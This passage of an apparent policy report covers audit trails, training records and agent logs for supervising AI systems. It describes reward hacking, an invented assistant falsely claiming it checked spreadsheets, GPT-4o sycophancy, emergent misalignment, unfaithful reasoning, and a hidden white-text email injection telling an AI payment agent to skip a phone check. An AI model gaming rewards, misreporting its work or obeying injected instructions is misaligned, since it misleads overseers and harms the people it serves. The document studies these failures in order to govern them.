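Much of the increase came from growth in trading. The SEC had expected 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion in 2024. That volume was more than ten times the forecast, while the 2025 budget was about four and a half times the estimate. Cloud computing cost $135 million in 2024, or less than a dollar per million records.

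Much of the data had limited value. Options dealers revise their price quotes constantly, and the median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. In December 2024 the SEC stopped requiring FINRA CAT to link the dealers' quotes into full order histories and allowed cheaper storage of some older files. According to the exchanges' figures in the SEC's order, these changes should save about $30 million in the first year. With other savings, they reduced the 2025 budget to $188 million. An AI supervisor could avoid similar costs by requiring firms to keep most logs in a common format and linking them only when someone has a reason to examine them.

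The industry also objects to how the CAT is run. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* argues that brokers pay most of the costs but have no say in decisions, while the SEC, which benefits most from the data, has no incentive to limit spending. FINRA, which owns the system jointly with the exchanges, has complained that four exchange groups control 21 of the 27 votes. A federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangements in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass their costs to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*.

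Privacy has been just as contentious. The 2016 plan required the CAT to collect investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC dropped the social security numbers and full dates of birth in 2020, and the names, addresses and birth years of Americans in 2025. In January 2026 it removed the remaining requirements to collect personal information and let the exchanges delete what they had collected. The CAT still gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one person's trades across several brokers, but they must ask a broker to find out who that person is.

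Critics still worry about the database's security. In July 2026 the American Securities Association, another trade group, cited leaked SEC case files as evidence that the agency could not protect personal data (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*). SIFMA is concerned that regulators can download large sets of trading data into other systems, which gives hackers more places to attack. It would prefer regulators to analyse the data inside a secure workspace.

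The privacy reform also made it harder to end duplicate reporting. SIFMA wants the SEC to retire the electronic blue sheets because brokers now report many of the same trades twice. But regulators still rely on the blue sheets for customers' names, which the CAT no longer holds. SIFMA suggests replacing them with a more secure system for requesting names. That seems sensible, since investigators need the names behind only a small fraction of trades.

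The best argument for keeping the CAT is that no other record shows orders across all the markets. Spoofing, for example, is a form of manipulation in which a trader places large orders to move the price and cancels them before anyone can accept. Blue sheets list only completed trades, so they omit the cancelled orders that are evidence of spoofing. A regulator could request those orders from each exchange separately, but would have to know which ones to ask.

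Even the CAT's opponents now mostly want to reform it. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed running the system itself, with money from Congress, while collecting substantially the same trading data. The American Securities Association welcomed the plan, although its president still called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Brokers, exchanges and FINRA had already supported public funding. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment.

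The proposal would make the agency that decides what to collect responsible for the cost. It would also let Congress weaken market surveillance by cutting the SEC's budget, a serious risk for any supervisor whose work annoys powerful firms.

### Naming the algorithm behind a trade

European rules are the closest existing model for tracing a machine's decision because, unlike the CAT, they require brokers to name the computer program behind an order.

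Under MiFID II, a package of EU market rules that took effect in January 2018, investment firms report their trades to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. Each report has one field for the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and another for the one that carried it out. A person's code typically comes from a passport or national identity number. The firm gives each algorithm its own code, which it must use consistently and never reassign. Exchanges must keep these details for five years, for orders as well as completed trades.

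Suppose an asset manager uses one program to decide on the sale of a million shares and another to divide the sale into thousands of small orders. If the price collapses, the regulator can search for every trade that carries either program's code. It can then require the firm to describe its strategy, the limits on the programs and the tests it ran before using them.

Other rules link each trading program to the people responsible for it. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. For every material change to the software, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once and identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each one. Under equivalent rules for lending, a bank's record of the nurse's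 refusal would carry a code leading to the instructions edited in April and the signature of the head of consumer lending.

These rules are limited because the firm chooses the codes and decides what counts as a new algorithm. This is manageable when programmers write explicit trading rules, since the program's text shows what changed. But a firm that retrains an AI model every night could keep the same identifier and surrounding code while the model's behaviour changed. For AI, the identifier would have to cover the weights and written instructions as well as the code. The firm also uses its own criteria to decide which program or person was primarily responsible for a trade, so the report may leave out others that contributed.

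A label can also be wrong because staff are mistaken about which software is running. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and orders on the eighth activated an old function that kept buying and selling. While trying to stop the losses, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. To reveal the mistake, each server would have had to read a version code from the software it was running and attach it to every order. A code that an employee typed into a form would not have revealed it.

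### Who audits the auditors

Regulators can't examine everything themselves, so they also rely on private auditors to check the annual accounts of listed companies. The companies pay these auditors, who may be reluctant to lose a valuable client.

Enron, an American energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after using partnerships to keep large debts out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from Enron in 2000 for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began asking questions. At the time, American accounting firms largely reviewed one another's work. Congress decided this was not enough and in 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors under the SEC's supervision. Listed companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory fee, so auditors can't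 withhold its funding.

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and those with fewer at least every three years. It also inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in America, although China blocked full access until 2022. Inspectors choose audits and read the working papers, which hold the evidence behind the auditor's opinion. Auditors must keep these papers for seven years, in enough detail that an experienced auditor with no connection to the job could understand what was done and why.

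PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 39 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46 percent in 2023. The share of company accounts that were wrong can't be inferred from these rates, because inspectors often choose difficult audits and a company's figures can be correct even if its auditor failed to check them properly. But a rate this high, more than twenty years after the PCAOB's creation, suggests that auditors need continuing inspection.

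Inspectors can be compromised too. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of audits that inspectors planned to review. KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for some of those audits. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and cheating in internal training exams. An AI developer that learned which systems or logs an auditor planned to sample could prepare in the same way.

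Germany had a public body for overseeing auditors when Wirecard, a payments company in the country's main share index, collapsed in June 2020. Wirecard had reported €1.9 billion in accounts at two banks in the Philippines, but both banks said it was not a customer and that the documents were false. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee to check large sums that Wirecard claimed to hold at a bank in Singapore, without asking the bank directly.

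EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts once it learned that the Philippine documents were false, but by then investors had relied on its earlier approvals for years. In 2023, the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. Germany's financial regulator had also erred when it responded to the newspaper's 2019 allegations about Wirecard's accounts by temporarily banning investors from betting against the shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists.

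The Wirecard case alone can't prove that being paid by Wirecard caused EY to miss the fraud, since SEC examiners took no fees from Madoff and made much the same mistake. Better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues compared ordinary audits with a new system in which auditors were assigned to factories at random, earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded a limit on particles in the air, when 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the factories they audited cut their emissions.

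Because the researchers made several changes together, they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid. AI regulators could still copy all the changes by choosing the auditor, paying it from a levy on developers and repeating a sample of its tests.

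## Records of how a model was designed and trained

To find out why an AI model behaves as it does, a supervisor has to rely heavily on records of how the developer made it, because engineers can't reliably predict a model's behaviour by reading its weights. An FAA inspector can compare a finished aircraft with its drawings, but an AI model has no drawings to compare it with.

### What a supervisor would need

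A supervisor needs to know the sources of the training data and the rules used to filter it, and to see samples of what remained. If a developer says it excluded papers on nerve agents, its rules show only what it meant to exclude, but a supervisor can check the samples for papers the filter missed. Data records also help a supervisor judge test scores, because a model can do well on questions whose answers appeared in its training data.

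Legal duties often depend on how much computing was used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations.

A supervisor also needs a dated log of training runs, including failed ones, and some of the model's checkpoints. These are copies of the weights that developers save during training so that a hardware failure doesn't force them to start again. Testing a checkpoint later shows how the model behaved at that point in its training. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so 100 checkpoints would cost about $4,000 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. The files needed to resume training are several times larger, but storing them would still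 cost a tiny fraction of what training does. Theft is a more serious concern than storage costs, because every checkpoint is another copy of the model to guard.

Much of post-training consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model gives the results a score, called the reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A flaw in the scoring can teach the model a bad habit. For example, if a coding task rewards software that passes all its tests, the model may learn to delete the tests that fail. A supervisor therefore needs the tasks, the scoring programs and any instructions to human raters, in the versions the developer used. The developer should also record every change to its safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons, with the date and the reason.

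Test records should include abandoned tests. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each version of a safety test. A developer that tries four independent versions has a 94 percent chance of at least one pass, and anyone who sees only that pass will think the model safer than it is. Developers also abandon tests for innocent reasons, such as a software bug, so they should record why each test was abandoned.

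Developers use their most advanced models internally before releasing them. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain that this stage lasts weeks or months. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A supervisor would want to know when internal use began, which systems the model could reach and what went wrong.

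Finally, a supervisor needs to know who approved each important step and on what evidence. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors similar material, including interviews with staff and records of how the company trains models, allocates computing and makes decisions.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has separate documentation rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, which include those that banks use to assess borrowers.

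Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date and provide it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, or to national authorities, according to the Commission's *Article 53* page. *Annex XI*, as published online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists the minimum contents, which include the origin of the data, the cleaning methods, the computing used, the training time, and the main design choices with the reasons for them. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also include evaluation results and describe any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples).

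Two exemptions narrow these duties. Developers of open-source models need not prepare this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. A firm that modifies someone else's model has to document only the modification. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it has to do so only if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Hardly any bank or hospital that adapts a large model will use nearly that much.

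The rules for high-risk systems are stricter about approvals. Under Article 11, the supplier must complete the documentation before the system goes on the market, though the European Commission's *Article 11* page notes that smaller firms may use a simplified form. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the documentation must contain, including decisions about trade-offs, test logs and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". In the nurse's case, someone would have had to sign the April report that found 9 errors in 60 applications. The supplier must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. However, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* page, the rules' start has been postponed to December 2027 for uses such as lending and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

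Article 53 sets no period for keeping documentation of general-purpose models, although developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there who keeps a copy for ten years. Developers can sign the AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, signatories keep current and earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release.

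The code's safety and security chapter goes much further, but only for the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, what conditions would invalidate that justification and how the company decided to proceed. The report must include all test results relevant to the risks and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

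### What American states require

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, relies more on published summaries. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and considers them when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model.

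California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to cover only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that misjudged thousands of loan applications would fall outside this definition. The law's duty to keep records is also narrow. The only retention period in its text, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is five years for material that a developer redacts from its published documents.

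New York first adopted stronger duties than California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the act, as signed in December 2025, required large developers to keep documentation of their safety protocol for five years and summaries of annual audits for the life of the model plus five years. The state has since brought the law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes only one retention duty in the amended version, which covers redacted material. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois has a similar five-year rule but also requires summaries in a machine-readable format and, from 2028, an annual independent audit.

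All three states require large developers to send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are usually due every three months, but California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, and so does Illinois, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Six weeks of internal use, as with Mythos Preview, could begin and end between two summaries. The EU code requires a developer to describe how it has used a model, including to build or test other models, but only when the model goes on the market. A developer that kept a model entirely for its own use might never have to provide this description.

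| Record | EU Act and code, for the most advanced models | California, New York and Illinois frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and filtering | Description | Not required |
| Computing used | Amount and training time | Not required |
| Training runs and checkpoints | General description of training | Not required |
| Tasks and rewards | Description of methods | Not required |
| Changes to safeguards | Updated report after material changes | Summary if the model changes substantially |
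| Test results | Relevant results, with samples | Summary |
| Abandoned tests | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Internal use | Description at release | Regular summaries of risk assessments |
| Approvals | How the company decided | General account of the process |

Neither the EU rules nor the state laws require developers to keep checkpoints. The code requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, so it allows signatories to delete this evidence. A developer must describe its training methods to EU authorities but does not have to keep the tasks and scoring programs themselves. None of these laws requires a log of internal use or a list of abandoned tests. A developer could argue that a test it stopped early produced no result to report.

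The gap in approval records is smaller in the EU. Signatories must assign responsibility for risk to particular executives or committees and keep track of key decisions. A supervisor could probably find out who approved a release, but might not be able to tell which test results that person had seen.

### Tracing a harmful tendency to its source

In another invented example, a developer releases an office assistant in September. In November an accountant notices that it claims to have checked spreadsheets when it has not. An investigator asks which stage of training produced this tendency.

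The investigator first runs the released model without the product's written instructions. It still makes false claims, so the instructions are not the main cause. She then gives each checkpoint the same 1,000 spreadsheet tasks.

| Checkpoint | False claims in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| After training on example conversations | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, week 2 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning, week 4 | 61 |
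| Released model | 64 |

The training log shows that engineers added 20,000 accounting tasks in week 3. According to the saved scoring program, a model earned full marks if it gave the right total and stated that it had checked the figures, whether or not it had done so. The test records show that the developer had looked for false claims before release, but only in coding tasks.

This is strong evidence, but engineers may have changed something else in week 3. To check, the developer could resume training from the week-2 checkpoint without the accounting tasks, and then again with the tasks and a corrected scoring program. If false claims stayed rare both times, the faulty scoring would almost certainly be the cause. Without the checkpoints, the investigator would know only that the released model had the tendency and that the scoring program looked suspicious.

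One of the code's recitals acknowledges part of this problem, warning that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of a serious incident. Signatories must then report the root cause, including the inputs, the harmful outputs and any safeguards that failed. But the code does not expressly require them to trace the behaviour back to a training stage, and they may lack the files to do so.

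In April 2025, OpenAI had to work out why an update to its GPT-4o model had made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. It suspected a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but thought several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own might have caused the problem together. Finding the combination responsible is hard even with full records, because testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 training runs.

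Pre-training is even harder to investigate. A model that has only been pre-trained continues a text instead of following requests, so its score on the accounting tasks would mean little. The model may have learned from millions of human emails to claim that it has checked things, and the faulty reward may only have strengthened the habit. If so, both stages played a part, and scientists have no agreed way to measure how much each contributed. Repeating a frontier model's pre-training with different data would usually cost too much, and a cheaper experiment on a small model might give a different answer.

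The harmful behaviour may also look nothing like the data that caused it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, and the resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. An investigator who searched those examples for malicious advice would have found none. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, a firm that alters one must document the change only if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and training on so few examples takes far less.

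Full records are therefore more likely to reveal a faulty change in post-training than a cause in the pre-training data. That may be enough to decide who was at fault. In the accounting case, the developer rewarded the model for saying it had checked its work and never tested whether it had. That was careless even if the habit began earlier.

### Recording the judgments behind the results

Even complete test records can leave out why the developer thought the results were good enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that safety claims depend on judgments that developers present as technical facts or don't explain at all. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the task. This assumption is cautious, because it risks overstating the danger, but it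 is still a judgment. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. Better tests could measure how much harder monitoring had become, but someone would still have to judge how much was acceptable.

The third example concerns company policy. Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, yet a few days later its chief executive committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that all these decisions may be defensible. Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers have to make such judgments. Developers could still decide as they liked but would have to explain each decision, and the AI Office could compare their answers.

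The code already requires some of this, since signatories must justify why they consider a model's risks acceptable. But Martino Lena is right that it lets them decide how much to explain, including about why they stopped testing. Testers tend to find more problems the longer they look, so a company with a launch date has a reason to stop early, and a list of the problems found won't show whether it did.

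The main worry about compulsory records of judgment is that they would produce defensive paperwork. A manager who expects a regulator or a claimant's lawyer to read a release memo may vaguely mention every conceivable risk so that nobody can say one was overlooked. Staff may voice their real doubts only in person, or in private messages like those that brokers failed to preserve. The messages between Boeing's pilots were useful to prosecutors partly because the pilots were not writing for them. Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to examine how companies make safety decisions, warn that audits could become "a checkbox exercise".

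This worry is well founded for long justifications written after a decision, but less so for short entries written beforehand. Before a test begins, the developer could record how long it will run, what result would delay the release and who will decide. Anyone who later departed from the plan would add the date and a reason. Such an entry is hard to write defensively because its author does not yet know the result. Medical researchers similarly register their trials in advance so that they can't quietly change the measure of success afterwards.

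Records of disagreement can also be short. Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because test scores and trial users' reactions were good, and later called this the wrong decision. A supervisor could have learned most of what it needed to know from two sentences written at the time, one giving the testers' concern and the other the company's reason for overruling it.

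Legal protection might make staff more willing to write such sentences. Under the code, reporting a serious incident is already not an admission of wrongdoing, and a law could treat a recorded doubt the same way while still punishing false entries. Limiting the number of entries would also help. Martino Lena estimates that a model's safety depends on dozens of judgments, and a compulsory explanation for each could make the important ones hard to find. A supervisor could start by requiring explanations for the decisions to begin internal use, weaken a safeguard, stop a test early and release the model.

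## Logs of what a deployed system does

Only a log can show what a system did to a particular person, though training records can show how a model picked up a habit. The idea of making machines keep a log for investigators comes partly from robotics. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and information about their internal state. They argued that investigators would need this record to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident. Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an “Ethical Black Box”* quotes Winfield as saying that without one it would be "more or less impossible to tell what happened".

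*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) outlines what a recorder on Pepper, a humanoid robot, should capture, including the robot's position, the state of its internet connection and the high-level decisions of its AI. A draft technical standard, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), followed. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a rehearsal in which volunteers acted out an accident involving a wearable robot. Other volunteers then practised investigating it by combining the recorder's data with interviews of the wearer and witnesses. A staged accident can't show how well this method would work after a real one, when witnesses may have reasons to lie.

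A software agent's log can follow the same pattern by recording what the agent received, decided and did.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will make logging compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that assess borrowers. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page. The log must cover events that help people notice risks or substantial changes, monitor the system after its release and oversee its daily operation.

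Article 12 lists specific contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a street with a police watchlist. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. The logs need not include inputs that produced no match, so if the system overlooks a wanted person, that person's image may be missing from the log.

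Article 12 covers the ability to record logs, and Articles 19 and 26 cover how long to keep them. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. A provider is the firm that markets the system or puts it into service under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Other laws can override this minimum, especially data protection law, which may require earlier deletion.

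Banks must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires, so the refused nurse's log might well be kept for longer than six months. A job applicant has less protection. If she learned eight months after her rejection that the same software had turned down other women over fifty, the employer might already have legally deleted the log.

The duties also cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls. A bank that runs its own lending system on an outside developer's model must keep its own logs of exchanges with the model, but these articles do not require the model's developer to keep the developer's logs of them.

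An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, along with the documentation rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 or August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, points out that systems on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer could therefore install a hiring system in November 2027 and use it for years without keeping these logs.

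### The unfinished standard

Article 12 has little detail on what to record, so most of that detail will come from technical standards. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI logging. A European companion, EN 18229-1, builds on it and adapts it to the AI Act. Standards are voluntary, but once the EU formally cites one, a firm that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

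Neither standard was ready when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reviewed them in June. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and the European one, EN 18229-1, had just gone out for comment. A project page from DIN, Germany's standards body, still lists the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). EN 18229-1 is forecast to be published on 30 May 2027, which would leave firms about six months before the first deadline.

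CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft of the international standard, says a typical log entry contains a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data and a severity label. Events worth recording include user requests and their outcomes, suspected attacks, a gradual decline in the model's performance and human interventions. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, adds that logs should identify users where privacy permits and that firms should keep long term only what the law requires.

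Under the draft, each firm decides which events matter, based on its system's risks. This is reasonable because a hospital's scan reader and a bank's loan assessor fail in different ways, and the draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what to log until a system is running. But a firm that doesn't foresee a risk may not log the evidence of it. As a partial safeguard, the firm must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. A supervisor could read that explanation before anything goes wrong and ask for more.

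The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), sets a stricter rule for systems that could cause irreversible harm, whose logs must be kept until people can identify the harm and attribute it. This is a better test than six months, which could end before anyone finds the harm, just as two hours of cockpit sound was too short. But the draft defines traceability narrowly, as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's operation to check that it matched the approved version and stayed within its intended purpose. A firm could meet that test without being able to say who had changed the system's instructions.

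In late November the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to make the drafting of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### One entry in an agent's log

In an invented example, a housing association uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. On 14 October the agent pays a plumber's invoice for £8,400, but the money goes to a fraudster. The table shows a good log entry for the payment and which links in the chain of responsibility each field supports.

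| Field | Entry | Link it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:32:07.418 | The action |
| Model version | Release 4.1, with a code computed from its weights | The system version; the test results |
| Settings | Randomness low, payment tool on, web access off | The system version |
| Instructions | Standing instructions, version 31; task: pay this week's invoices | The system version; the release approval |
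| Tool called | Payment tool, £8,400 to account ending 2207 | The action |
| Data returned | Payment accepted, number 88213 | The harmful event |
| Permission used | Payments up to £10,000, granted by the finance director on 2 September | The duty breached |
| Agent | Payments agent 3, run 5519, step 12 | The action |
| Acting for | Accounts clerk, staff code 0417 | The duty breached |
| Human approval | Clerk approved at 09:31:58 after seeing a one-line summary | The duty breached |

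When the plumber complains, the payment number links his missing money to this entry. The entry does not contain the test results or the name of the manager who approved the system's release, but an investigator can use the version numbers to identify which test report and approval to ask for. The permission field should name the permission but not record the password or key behind it, because anyone who obtained the log could otherwise make payments.

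On its own, this entry looks faultless, because the amount was correct, the payment was within the limit and a person approved it. The cause is at step 5 of the same run, where the agent read an email that appeared to come from the plumber and gave new bank details. The email also contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading it to skip the usual phone check. An investigator can find that instruction only if the log includes the data returned at step 5. A log that listed only the tools used would show only that the agent opened an email and then changed an account number.

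The approval field needs similar detail. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check what. If the log recorded only "approved", the clerk would probably get the blame. A copy of her screen would show that she saw the supplier's name and the amount, with no warning that the account number had changed minutes earlier. The association might then blame whoever designed the screen instead.

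### Giving an agent an identity

The housing association can identify the agent in its own log, but the outside firms the agent deals with may not be able to. Each firm usually sees only a login token, a digital pass that lets software act on a customer's account. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a common type of token cannot link one agent's activity across services, or link a helper agent to the agent that created it. The association's bank and email provider might therefore each record part of what the agent did without being able to match their records.

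Several proposals would give agents identifiers that other parties could see. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching an identifier to some of an agent's outputs, such as purchases, to link each one to the agent, its user, its developer and its deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) works out a design in more detail and compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history.

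In this scheme, each ID refers to an instance, which is roughly one chat session or one run of an agent. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one. The ID contains or links to information such as test results, past incidents and which instances created this one. If someone told an agent to run a propaganda campaign and it created a thousand helpers, each writing to a different person, an investigator who found one helper could use its ID to trace the original agent.

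An ID helps only if it is genuine. Chan and colleagues suggest encrypted connections to guard against attackers altering an ID on its way to the recipient. They suggest digital signatures to guard against invented IDs, and existing methods for binding labels to content to guard against real IDs being attached to a different agent. Even then, the recipient has to trust whoever issued the ID. Attackers could also steal valid IDs, or use them to identify a particular victim's agents.

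The proposals differ on who should issue the identifiers. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) prefers identifiers that an agent's operator can generate cryptographically, without a central provider. These avoid dependence on one company or government and can prove that the same key signed two messages, but they do not reveal who holds the key. Tracing harm is therefore hard without a register that connects the identifier to a legally responsible person or firm, at least for agents that spend money.

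Chan and colleagues suggest that a service could see that an ID is valid while only government authorities could learn who the user is. They recommend limited experiments, starting where agents make payments or contact people. That caution still seems right, because the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described identity schemes for agents as at an early stage and judged it too soon to say whether they would work at scale.

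### How much storage logs need

Text takes up little space. Suppose people hold one billion conversations with a chatbot every day, and each takes up 10 kilobytes, or roughly 1,600 words. The total is 10 terabytes a day, or about 1,800 terabytes over six months. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing six months of conversations would cost about $36,000 a month.

Agents produce much longer records because their logs include the documents, web pages and program outputs they read. If a run has 200 steps and each adds 50 kilobytes, the transcript is 10 megabytes, a thousand times the size of a chat. Some agents operate a computer using screenshots, and 1,000 screenshots of 500 kilobytes each take up 500 megabytes. The table is based on an assumed 10 million text-based runs a day and one million with screenshots.

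| Type of record | Number per day | Size of each | Added per day | Held after six months | Storage cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1 billion | 10 KB | 10 TB | 1.8 PB | $36,000 |
| Agent runs, text only | 10 million | 10 MB | 100 TB | 18 PB | $364,000 |
| Agent runs with pictures | 1 million | 500 MB | 500 TB | 91 PB | $1.8 million |

Agent runs make up about 1 percent of the records in this example but more than 98 percent of the storage. Even so, $2.2 million a month is a modest sum for a company with a billion conversations a day.

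Storage could cost far more if the log is carelessly designed. An agent's software typically sends the model the whole history of the run at every step. A log that saved each of these requests in full would store the first 50 kilobytes 200 times, the next 50 kilobytes 199 times, and so on. The transcript would grow from 10 megabytes to 50 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about one gigabyte. At 10 million runs a day, six months of logs would then cost about $37 million a month to store. Saving each piece once and having later entries refer to it avoids this duplication.

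Storage costs too little to excuse a small deployer from keeping logs. If the housing association's agents made 200 text-based runs a day, six months of transcripts would fit on an ordinary laptop and cost about $7 a month to keep online. Searching and linking logs costs extra, as the operators of the Consolidated Audit Trail learned, and firms also need backup copies.

### What a log cannot explain

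The log in the nurse's case shows that the system entered an income of zero, but not why. Even a complete record of the calculations inside the model would consist of billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret.

An investigator could get closer to the cause by rerunning her statements many times under both the old and new instructions. Repetition is necessary because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same statements might produce the right income on one attempt and zero on the next. If the income came out as zero in 15 of 100 attempts under the new instructions and in none of 100 under the old ones, the missing line about benefits would be a likely cause. For an agent that uses the web, this works only if the log includes the contents of the pages it read, since those pages may have since changed or disappeared.

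Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent.

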